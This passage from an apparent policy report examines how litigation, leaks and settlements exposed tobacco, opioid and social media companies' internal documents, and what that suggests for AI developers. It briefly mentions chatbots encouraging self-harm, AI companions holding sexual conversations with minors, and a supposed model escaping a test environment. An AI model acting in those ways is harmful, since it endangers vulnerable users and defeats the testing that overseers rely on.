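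Families have good reasons to settle. A trial could force them to relive a child's death in front of reporters, and they might lose. Their lawyers must follow the client's wishes even if a trial would benefit the public. A family can try to limit a confidentiality clause to the settlement amount so that they can talk about what happened, but the protective order would still bind them.

A state can still investigate after a private settlement. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies the same month and can seek many of the same records.

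### Laws against hiding public hazards

A few states limit secrecy when a lawsuit involves a danger to the public. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars judges from issuing orders that conceal a "public hazard" or information that would help people protect themselves from it. It also makes private agreements to conceal such a hazard unenforceable and lets journalists challenge them in court.

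The act defines a hazard as something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury", which might cover a chatbot that had encouraged several users to harm themselves. It probably would not cover a model that had escaped from a test environment without hurting anyone, even if another escape could be very dangerous.

Texas has a broader rule, which treats unfiled discovery as a court record if it concerns matters with a "probable adverse effect upon the general public health or safety". A judge must hold a public hearing before sealing such material. The rule doesn't require a past injury, so it could cover a safety test with worrying results, but it excludes discovery in cases brought to protect trade secrets.

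These laws are of limited use in federal court, where judges generally apply federal rules to discovery and sealing. The Florida and Texas suits against Character Technologies were both in federal court. Since the 1990s, members of Congress have repeatedly proposed national laws to limit secrecy about public hazards, but none has passed.

California restricts secret settlements over certain sexual offenses and elder abuse. A 2022 bill would have extended similar limits to defective products and environmental hazards, but the legislature did not pass it. A family suing OpenAI in San Francisco can therefore generally agree to keep the company's safety tests secret in return for a larger payment.

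## How tobacco and opioid documents became public

A settlement can require a company to publish its internal documents instead of keeping them secret. In 1998, settlements with Minnesota and 46 other states required the largest cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal files. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, must release more than 30 million documents under a bankruptcy plan that took effect in 2026. In both industries, the public waited decades for these releases, and leaks and journalists' court motions had already made some of the most important documents public.

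### Four decades of defeats for smokers

In 1953, Claude Teague, a scientist at the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the research on smoking and cancer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three British scientists visited the leading American companies in 1958 and reported that almost everyone they met believed smoking caused the disease. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes both documents, which stayed in company files for decades.

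Smokers began suing in 1954, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, and the industry boasted for more than 40 years that it had never lost a case. In a 1960 trial against R.J. Reynolds over a man's cancer, the judge thought the jury had never got past whether smoking had caused it. Ciresi and colleagues, who later represented Minnesota against the industry, argue that documents such as Teague's would surely have changed the verdict. This is less certain than they suggest, because Teague was only summarizing other people's studies. But jurors would at least have learned that one of the company's scientists took the evidence seriously.

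By the 1980s, the companies were arguing that everyone knew the risks and that smokers had chosen to take them. Proof of addiction would have undermined that defense. The general counsel of another cigarette company, Brown & Williamson, had written in 1963 that "nicotine is addictive", but the smokers' lawyers did not have the document.

Plaintiffs' lawyers got their first large set of internal tobacco company papers in a suit by Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker with lung cancer. Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, estimates that her case and others in the 1980s produced about 1.7 million pages. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 in 1988, after her death, but an appeals court overturned the award. In 1993, after ten years of litigation, her lawyers' firm asked to withdraw from its tobacco cases, partly because of the cost. An R.J. Reynolds lawyer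 had boasted in a 1988 memo that the company won by making its opponents spend all their money.

### The Brown & Williamson leak

In 1994, Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of the company's internal documents. Someone anonymously sent a set of leaked papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who gave them to the university's library. Brown & Williamson sued to have them removed but lost, and the California Supreme Court rejected its appeal, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* (Glantz, 2025) puts the original collection at 1,381 documents, or about 9,000 pages.

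The leaked papers were few compared with those the companies still held, but no protective order covered them, so doctors and journalists could use them immediately. The Journal of the American Medical Association devoted an issue to them the following year.

### Minnesota's suit

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. Because the state was suing over its own costs, the companies could not easily defend themselves by arguing that smokers had chosen to smoke. Minnesota refused the companies' offer to hand over only the documents they had already produced in other cases, although many observers thought there was little left to find.

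| Company | Pages produced before Minnesota's suit | Pages produced in Minnesota |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown & Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
| British American Tobacco group | None | Several million |

The industry produced about 35 million pages in total. Minnesota's lawyers could search them because they had also won the companies' own indexes. R.J. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million compiling its index and argued that the work belonged to its lawyers. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to hand over only basic facts about each document, such as its date, author and title. He calculated that five lawyers working 12 hours a day and spending a minute on each page would need nine years to read nine million pages. The dispute over the indexes lasted 16 months and went as far as the US Supreme Court.

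Judge Fitzpatrick called Philip Morris's failure to search its foreign affiliates for documents "an egregious attempt to hide information". The American Tobacco Company never fully obeyed his orders, so he told jurors they could assume its missing research would have hurt its case.

The longest fight was over more than 230,000 documents that the companies withheld as privileged, claiming they were confidential legal communications or lawyers' work. Minnesota relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses the privilege if it used the lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud. In May 1997, Fitzpatrick found enough initial evidence to apply the exception. He cautioned that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*.

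The companies wanted a separate ruling on every document. Fitzpatrick instead had a court-appointed lawyer assess the documents by category. Minnesota's Supreme Court declined to interfere, calling line-by-line review "an impossibility". On April 6, 1998, with the trial under way, the US Supreme Court refused to halt the release. The companies delivered more than 100 boxes that afternoon (McCallum, 1998, *DOC RELEASE...State's attorneys get doctors 3 years later*).

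The boxes contained about 39,000 documents, and many had little to do with legal advice. R.J. Reynolds had listed one as a report that would help its lawyers advise on "a smoking and health issue". It was a 1955 scientific report called "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies". A congressional committee also subpoenaed the documents, and they soon appeared online.

### From the 1998 settlements to the UCSF archive

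The case settled on May 8, 1998, just before it was to go to the jury. The companies agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. They also had to keep two document depositories open to the public for ten years, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England.

In November, the major companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 other states. It required them to publish documents from the states' lawsuits on their own websites and to keep updating the sites until 2010. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China* points out that Japan Tobacco did not sign the agreement and so disclosed nothing under it.

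In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a Justice Department suit that the leading tobacco companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking. She ordered them to keep sending documents to Minnesota (MPR News' *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006)), and they had to publish new litigation documents until 2021.

Because each of these duties had an end date, the public needed a permanent copy. In 2002 UCSF opened an online archive of 40 million pages that the companies had given to the state attorneys general. British American Tobacco was not a party to the national agreement and only had to maintain the depository in Guildford. UCSF got a grant to copy those files and finished adding them to a public website in 2008, ten years after the settlement. By May 2025 the university's document library, which now covers several industries,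 held 24.2 million documents and 136.5 million pages.

### Purdue's records in Kentucky

Purdue and three current and former executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to fraudulently marketing OxyContin, and the company agreed to pay $600 million. Because they pleaded guilty, there was no trial to make the evidence public. Kentucky sued Purdue over its marketing the same year and obtained 17 million pages of documents in discovery. In August 2015, the state's lawyers took sworn testimony from Richard Sackler, a former Purdue president and a member of the family that owned the company.

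Four months later, Kentucky settled for $24 million and agreed to destroy its copies of the 17 million pages. But some of the documents remained in a sealed file at a courthouse in Pike County, according to ProPublica's *What You Should Know About Richard Sackler's Long-Sought Deposition*. In 2016, the health news website STAT asked the court to unseal the file. Judge Steven Combs agreed in May, writing that he saw "no higher value" than letting the public see the facts for themselves.

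Purdue's appeals kept the file closed for three more years. In early 2019, ProPublica obtained a leaked copy of Sackler's 337-page testimony and published it with STAT. ProPublica reported that the testimony showed Sackler had supported a decision to conceal OxyContin's strength from doctors. Kentucky's Supreme Court declined to hear Purdue's last appeal that August. Louisville Public Media (2019) carried a report that 17 million pages were on their way to Pike County, though ProPublica reported that the court file had never contained the full set.

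### The national pill data

By 2019, about 1,300 cities, counties and tribes had sued opioid manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies in federal court. Judge Dan Polster oversaw the combined cases in Cleveland and pressed both sides to settle. Purdue alone had provided more than 45 million pages confidentially. Massachusetts used some of them in its own suit against Purdue and the Sacklers. The details became public when the state's complaint was released without redactions.

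The most revealing evidence came from a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) database of opioid shipments. Drug companies must report their shipments to the agency, and the database records the seller, buyer, date and number of doses. Polster ordered the DEA to give the plaintiffs its data for 2006 to 2014, but a protective order barred them from publishing it.

Two news organizations requested the data under state public-records laws, which apply to counties even when they are plaintiffs. HD Media, which publishes newspapers in West Virginia, asked a county there, and The Washington Post asked two counties in Ohio. Data from an earlier lawsuit had already helped one of HD Media's newspapers win a Pulitzer Prize and had prompted a congressional investigation (LexPlug's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*).

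Polster refused to let the counties release the data. According to Courthouse News, he said it was a "bedrock principle that discovery is a private process" meant to help lawyers prepare for trial and, in this case, to settle. His concern was reasonable, because companies may resist discovery more if anything they hand over could reach a newspaper. But he had already rejected the main arguments for secrecy when the DEA objected to giving the plaintiffs the data, finding that sales figures more than three years old posed no risk of competitive harm.

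On June 20, 2019, the Sixth Circuit overturned Polster's decision, holding that he had abused his discretion by denying the newspapers access, and sent the case back to him to consider a narrower order (*In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, 2019). Polster then lifted the restrictions on data up to the end of 2012 (*In re Nat'l Prescription Opiate Litig*, 2019). The Washington Post published the data in July and counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills over seven years. Readers could look up how many had gone to their county and which companies had sent them.

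### Publication as a price of settling

UCSF and Johns Hopkins University started an archive of 3,300 opioid documents in 2021 (FDAnews' *Two Universities Launch Archive for Opioid Litigation Documents*). It grew mainly because governments began to demand publication in settlements. The consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised opioid makers on how to increase sales, had to release more than 114,000 documents under a $573 million settlement with 47 states and other jurisdictions (India Education Diary's *New Documents Show McKinsey’s Role in Opioid Epidemic*). The manufacturer Mallinckrodt supplied another 1.4 million in 2022 (UCSF's *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker*, 2022). By February 2026 the archive held more than 6.6 million documents and 31 million pages.

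Purdue's own collection will be much larger. Under its first bankruptcy plan, Purdue Pharma (2021) promised a public collection that would start with about 13.7 million documents and later include hundreds of thousands of privileged ones. The US Supreme Court rejected that plan in 2024 because it shielded the Sacklers from lawsuits. A new plan, part of a $7.4 billion settlement, won court approval in November 2025 and took effect on May 1, 2026, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of Plan Effectiveness* (2026). Cole Schotz's *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named* describes a 14-member board that will oversee the release of about 100 million pages. The public waited five years longer than Purdue's first plan suggested because the documents were tied to a dispute about money and immunity.

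| How documents came out | Tobacco | Opioids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks | Brown & Williamson's papers, 1994 | Richard Sackler's testimony, 2019 |
| Discovery, at first only for the other side | 35 million pages in Minnesota by 1998 | 17 million pages in Kentucky; more than 45 million from Purdue in the federal cases |
| Settlement terms | Depositories and company websites from 1998 | Files from McKinsey, and from Purdue under its 2026 plan |
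| Journalists' court motions | No major release | Kentucky court file and national pill data, both 2019 |
| Other orders | Congressional subpoena in 1998; racketeering judgment in 2006 | None comparable |

### What the documents changed

The evidence is strongest for later lawsuits. Smokers no longer had to spend years obtaining the same documents from the companies, and juries began to side with them. In 2002, a Los Angeles jury ordered Philip Morris to pay $28 billion in punitive damages to one smoker, Betty Bullock. The judge cut this to $28 million, and a second jury later set it at $13.8 million. Kessler also relied heavily on internal documents in her racketeering ruling. She ordered the companies to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking, but their appeals delayed the first television and newspaper advertisements until November 2017 (*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry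 Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*).

Drug companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion over opioids, according to *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*. Publication of the documents was probably not the main reason, because the plaintiffs' lawyers had most of them long before the public did. Shareholders also cited the litigation to get board papers from the distributor AmerisourceBergen.

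The documents affected regulation more slowly. A Philip Morris scientist had warned in 1969 that describing cigarette smoke as a drug had "dangerous F.D.A. implications". The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, two years after the Brown & Williamson leak, citing evidence that companies controlled nicotine levels. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked this power, and Congress did not grant it until 2009.

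Researchers have used the archives the most. The UCSF Industry Documents Library (2023) counted 1,145 publications citing its documents by January 2023. One group used the Guildford files to find evidence of large-scale cigarette smuggling into China, which official trade figures could not show (*The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco*). The record is still incomplete. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reports that companies destroyed documents, and *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of* says that they still withhold some as privileged.

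Showing that publication improved anyone's health is much harder. Federal surveys found that about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 25% in 1997 and 12% in 2022. The rate fell by a little over half a percentage point a year both before and after the 1998 settlements. The later decline was faster in proportion to the number of smokers left, but cigarette companies had also raised prices to pay for the settlements, and many places had raised taxes and banned indoor smoking. Bloomberg Law's *Why Social Media Litigation Will Change the Game* (2026) argues that the litigation's most important effect was cultural. That is plausible, but a cultural effect is hard to separate from the effects of these other changes.

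Opioid prescribing fits the skeptical argument even better. Prescriptions per person peaked in 2012 and had fallen by more than 40% by 2019, the year the Kentucky file and the national pill data came out. New medical guidelines and state databases that let doctors check a patient's other prescriptions contributed to the decline, and earlier cases and news reports may have too. Deaths continued to rise after prescribing fell, as heroin and then illegally made fentanyl replaced pills. Publication came too late to prevent most of the harm the documents described.

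### Which conditions hold for AI

Disclosure worked in these cases partly because many plaintiffs had similar claims. Each new tobacco suit built on documents from earlier ones, and the opioid plaintiffs shared a single body of discovery. Families suing over chatbots and self-harm, and authors and publishers suing over copyright, are starting to be in a similar position. Loss-of-control incidents have produced far fewer suits, mainly California's case against OpenAI and the four nonprofits' case against five developers.

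State governments are also suing AI companies, and much earlier in the industry's history than they sued tobacco companies. Unlike a family that needs money to cover its costs, California, Florida and Texas can afford a long lawsuit and don't need to accept a confidential payment. But a state may still give up publication in a settlement, as Kentucky did when it promised to destroy Purdue's documents. The national pill data suggests another possible route. If a city or county sued an AI developer and obtained its incident logs, journalists could request them under the state's records law and challenge any protective order blocking their release.

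The injuries in both industries could be measured. States could add up the cost of treating smokers, and the pill data linked particular companies to particular counties. Some harms from AI can also be measured, including the cost of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A suicide is a definite injury, although the two sides may disagree about how much a chatbot contributed to it. No one can calculate damages for a catastrophe that a model might someday cause.

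The remaining condition is a settlement that requires publication, and no AI developer is known to have agreed to publish its internal safety documents as part of one. California could ask OpenAI for such a term, as North Carolina did with the e-cigarette maker Juul. Nearly 3 million documents are now public as a result, according to the UCSF Library.

The tobacco agreements suggest that a state settling with an AI company should ask for an index, searchable electronic copies, and a permanent archive that the company does not run. The settlement would also need an exception for documents that are dangerous to publish, such as a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, which might help someone build one. The tobacco agreements did not need this exception because old cigarette research was embarrassing but safe to publish. An independent reviewer would have to decide what to withhold,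 because the company could otherwise use the exception to hide evidence that it had ignored the test results.

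## What the social media lawsuits brought out

Smokers' lawyers worked for decades to get the tobacco companies' internal research. Families suing social media companies already had some comparable research when they filed, because an employee had leaked it. Lawsuits by the families and the states then brought out much more, including warnings from Meta's staff about AI chatbots.

### Frances Haugen's leak

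Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network before she left in 2021. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. The Journal began publishing articles about the documents in September 2021, and Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee three weeks later.

Of the leaked files, the lawsuits drew most on Instagram's research about teenagers. In a March 2020 presentation, researchers reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Meta objected that such figures covered only girls who were already struggling. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, more of the girls with the problem said Instagram helped than hurt. Some of the other research involved only 40 teenagers.

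These are fair objections to using the research as proof of harm. The girls were also judging for themselves how Instagram affected them, and they could have been wrong. But the research is much better evidence of what Meta knew, which is central to a claim that a company hid a danger.

The leak let plaintiffs make specific allegations before discovery opened. A group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who had spent years suing asbestos companies, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in response to Haugen's testimony and began filing suits for families.

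### Thousands of cases in two courts

*Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports 3,137 cases in the combined federal proceeding as of August 2026. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's suit against OpenAI, oversees them in Oakland. Thousands of similar cases are before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in a California state court in Los Angeles. The main defendants in both courts are Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube.

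The federal plaintiffs fall into four groups:

- young people and parents, who blame the apps for anxiety, depression and self-harm
- school districts, which say the apps created a mental health crisis in their schools
- 29 state attorneys general, who accused Meta of deceiving consumers and illegally collecting children's data
- Native American tribes

No court could try all these cases, so the judges chose a few representative ones, known as bellwethers, to try first. Gonzalez Rogers picked five injury cases and six from school districts. The verdicts are supposed to show both sides roughly what the remaining cases are worth.

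Some states sued in their own courts instead. Tennessee did so after taking part in the joint investigation, and New Mexico brought two cases against Meta.

By October 2025, the two combined proceedings had generated "millions of pages of internal documents", according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Massive Legal Siege’ Against Social Media Companies Looms* (2025).

### Suing over design instead of posts

The companies' best chance of avoiding discovery was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Judges had long used it to dismiss suits before a company had to hand over anything.

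Plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing over how the companies had built their apps. *Up in Smoke* (Wietlispach, 2025) traces this approach to *Lemmon v. Snap*, a case about three boys who died when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles per hour. One of them had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the parents blamed the company for designing a dangerous feature, not for publishing someone's post.

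In November 2023, Gonzalez Rogers applied this reasoning to the apps feature by feature. She let plaintiffs sue over weak parental controls, poor age checks and obstacles to deleting an account. She held that Section 230 barred design claims over other features, including endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, because those features involved publishing users' posts. A month earlier, Kuhl had let negligence claims go ahead in state court, taking a broader view of which features plaintiffs could challenge.

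Meta tried to appeal before trial and lost in August 2026. The appeals court held that Section 230 is a defense to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A company that loses its early motion must therefore usually go through discovery and trial before it can appeal on this ground. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that Meta can afford this, but that small websites can't and will take down lawful posts to avoid being sued. Her concern is reasonable, but the same rule also keeps large companies in discovery long enough for their internal research to come out.

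### The research and messages

Many of the most important documents became public in late 2025, when the companies asked both judges to rule for them without a trial. The plaintiffs had to answer with evidence, and documents attached to such motions are hard to keep sealed.

At a hearing in October 2025, Kuhl let the plaintiffs' lawyers display internal documents while the companies' request to seal them was pending. Bloomberg Law's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) describes what they contained. YouTube employees had written that people who watch videos to lift their mood quickly can become addicted. Meta's staff had noted that beauty filters can worsen body dissatisfaction. People at TikTok had described a "slot machine effect", and Snap had connected its "streaks", which count the days in a row that two users exchange messages, to compulsive use.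 The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these brief extracts, so they are stronger evidence that employees discussed the risks than of how large the risks were.

A month later, a brief in the federal case described Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen. According to Reuters, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project. One researcher insisted internally that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another employee compared keeping quiet about the findings to what tobacco companies had done.

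Meta replied that the study was flawed because participants who expected to feel better without Facebook did feel better. It also accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". The documents behind the brief were still sealed, so outsiders could not check either side's account of the study. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2020) had already reported small improvements in well-being among people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks. Project Mercury therefore matters mainly because of what Meta did after seeing similar results.

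The same brief quoted a chat in which a Meta researcher called Instagram "a drug" and a colleague replied, "We're basically pushers." Their tone suggests they were partly joking, and the exchange is weak evidence of anything Meta had measured.

In a 2021 Instagram survey, about 19% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images on the app. Reuters reported the figure in early 2026 from a deposition of Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri. Meta pointed out that the survey recorded what users remembered and that nobody had reviewed the images.

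Some evidence came out by accident. In October 2024, Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint against TikTok, and reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found they could read the redacted passages by copying and pasting the text. The passages described a test of a tool meant to limit teenagers' time on the app, in which average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok said the complaint quoted outdated documents out of context, though it is hard to see how context would explain such a small drop.

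Leaks also continued. In October 2025, Reuters published an internal study in which Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then examined what Instagram showed them. Posts related to eating disorders or body image made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's researchers noted that they could not tell whether Instagram was causing the bad feelings, since unhappy teenagers might seek out such posts.

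#### Meta's AI companions

New Mexico's child safety case against Meta produced internal messages from early 2024 about the company's AI companions, which are chatbots that play a character. Reuters reported on the messages in January 2026. Safety staff had warned that the chatbots could have romantic or sexual conversations with minors. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected in particular to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18. An employee wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots.

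Meta accused New Mexico of choosing documents selectively, and said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. Both accounts could be true, because a chief executive can ban explicit conversations and still refuse to give parents a way to turn the chatbots off. Meta had suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters shortly before the messages came out.

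These are the kind of staff warnings and launch decisions that people want to see from frontier developers. New Mexico obtained them in a suit it filed in December 2023, before employees wrote most of the messages.

### How long the public waited

| Document | Written | Became public | How | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram's body-image presentation | March 2020 | September 2021 | Haugen's leak | 18 months |
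| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | Court brief | About 5 years |
| Survey on unwanted nudity | 2021 | Early 2026 | Deposition in the federal case | More than 4 years |
| Warnings about AI companions | Early 2024 | January 2026 | New Mexico court filing | About 2 years |

Litigation was slower than the leak in every case, partly because the companies fought over what to unseal. Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears* reports that in June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers called the number of Meta's sealing requests "shocking" and "ridiculous". During the trial two months later, the states urged her to make Meta recheck every document it had withheld as privileged, according to Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*.

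### The 2026 verdicts and settlements

The first trial began in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Zuckerberg and Mosseri testified, and jurors saw a 2018 Meta document about winning teenagers by attracting them as "tweens".

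Meta had a good argument about causation. At the October hearing, its lawyer noted that K.G.M. was not addicted to Facebook, which also has notifications and endless scrolling. That suggested the posts on Instagram had affected her more than its design. The jury still found that Meta's and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Kuhl refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. California appeals often take more than a year, so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

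A New Mexico jury found in March that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law thousands of times, and set a penalty of $375 million. The state had argued that Meta concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation and knowingly harmed children's mental health. In August the judge added $567 million to address the harm. The changes he ordered include restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

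The federal trial of the states' claims opened in Oakland on August 18. A lawyer for the states told jurors that Meta had hidden what it knew, while Meta called its safety practices "best-in-class" (Law360's *'Profits Won'*). Before the trial, the states had proposed a penalty of $1.4 trillion and Meta had suggested $4 million. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the states' figure "unreasonable" and said Meta's was "not even a slap on the hand" (Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*).

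Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing on August 26, a day after Mosseri testified and before Zuckerberg could. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and restrict teenagers' late-night access and daily use. A separate agreement with Texas brought the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

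| Case | Result | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | Verdict against Meta and YouTube, March | $6 million | Both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico, child safety | Verdict in March, judge's order in August | $942 million | Meta disputes the verdict and said in March that it would appeal |
| Breathitt County schools, Kentucky | All four companies settled, May | $27 million | Closed |
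| Attorneys general, including Texas | Meta settled, August | Up to about $18 billion | Gonzalez Rogers has approved the main deal |
| New Mexico, privacy | Judge's order, October | $25 billion | Meta can appeal |
| R.K.C., S.J. and K.D.B., Los Angeles | Settled or withdrawn before trial | No damages award | Closed |

The $25 billion order concerned Facebook's assurances about privacy and harmful content. Jurors counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000 (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). That came to about $219 billion, but the judge reduced the penalty to roughly $570 per violation.

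Smaller awards give Meta little financial reason to change. It made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed unconcerned by the $942 million judgments (Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026)). At that rate of profit, Meta earns $942 million in less than six days and would need five months to earn the $25 billion.

The settlements also spared executives from testifying. Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been likely witnesses in the Los Angeles trial that the companies avoided in November, according to Kitson (2026) in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*.

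### How AI cases differ

Some of the same lawyers are now suing AI companies. Bergman's firm represented Megan Garcia against Character Technologies, and in November 2025 it helped file seven suits against OpenAI. As in the social media cases, the plaintiffs argue that the company designed its product to keep people using it and failed to warn them of the danger.

Section 230 should be less of an obstacle in suits over chatbots, because it covers content from third parties and a chatbot's answers look much more like the company's own. Plaintiffs may therefore obtain internal research through discovery sooner than they did with Instagram, where the arguments over Section 230 went on for years.

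AI companies also change their products much faster than social media companies do. Instagram had endless scrolling when its researchers studied teenagers in 2020 and still had it when jurors saw the evidence in 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 21 months after releasing it. Project Mercury's delay was longer than ChatGPT has existed. Old records could still show how a company decides to release a model, because managers may keep the same habits from one model to the next.

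The New Mexico privacy case is a better precedent than the addiction suits for AI risks that have not yet injured anyone, because the state won by proving that Meta had misled users. An attorney general could compare an AI developer's public assurances with its internal tests. California is already accusing OpenAI of giving false assurances about how it controlled its testing. But New Mexico won its $25 billion more than eight years after the public learned about Cambridge Analytica, and an AI developer could release dozens of models in that time.

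## How companies keep safety information out of litigation

Meta's internal research became evidence because employees had written it down, the company had kept it, and judges ordered Meta to hand it over. A company can try to prevent each of these steps. Courts can punish methods that break the rules of evidence, but they can do little about those that are ordinary legal advice.

### Sending research through lawyers

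Privilege protects requests for legal advice, but some companies try to extend it to other work by involving lawyers. A lawyer might commission a study, edit a draft, or just receive a copy of an email. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department accused the company of teaching employees to copy a lawyer on sensitive emails and add a request for advice, whether or not they needed any.

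A company that withholds a document must normally list it in a privilege log, with enough detail for the other side to challenge the claim. For example, the other side would likely challenge a claim over an email if the only lawyer on it was one of ten people copied. The judge can then read the document in private. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims over messages about its training data and its deletion of books downloaded from a pirate library, because the messages did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

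Even real legal advice loses its protection if the client used it to further a crime or fraud. Minnesota relied on this exception against the tobacco companies. In a copyright suit over Meta's AI training, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge* describes the bar for having a judge privately review a document as "relatively low". Getting the exception applied is harder. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) declined in September to apply it to another document in that case, because Meta had created the document after the alleged crime was complete.

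### The ruling on Meta's youth research

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of breaking consumer protection law. In 2025, the District's lawyers noticed that in four of the documents Meta had given them, researchers described advice from the company's lawyers. The District alerted Meta, which took the documents back as privileged. They dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing the combined federal suits over teenagers' mental health.

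Judge Yvonne Williams read the four documents in private and ruled for the District of Columbia on October 23, 2025. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* summarizes them. In two, researchers relayed advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use the passages. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams concluded that Meta had sought and followed advice to "obfuscate its potential liability".

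Her ruling covered only the four documents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to commit a crime, fraud or other misconduct, but expressly left open whether it had done so. She also rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived privilege by publicly denying that it buried research. Meta replied that these were routine, appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

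Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, accusing Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the documents (Curley (2026), in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Within ten days, two California judges had looked at the same four documents and disagreed with her.

| Court | Does the exception apply? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D.C. Superior Court (Williams) | Yes | Lawyers advised changing research to limit liability while suits were pending |
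| Federal court in California (Magistrate Judge Peter Kang) | No | Earlier versions of the research survived, so nobody had destroyed evidence |
| California state court in Los Angeles (Judge Carolyn Kuhl) | No | The record did not show that Meta had destroyed or concealed evidence |

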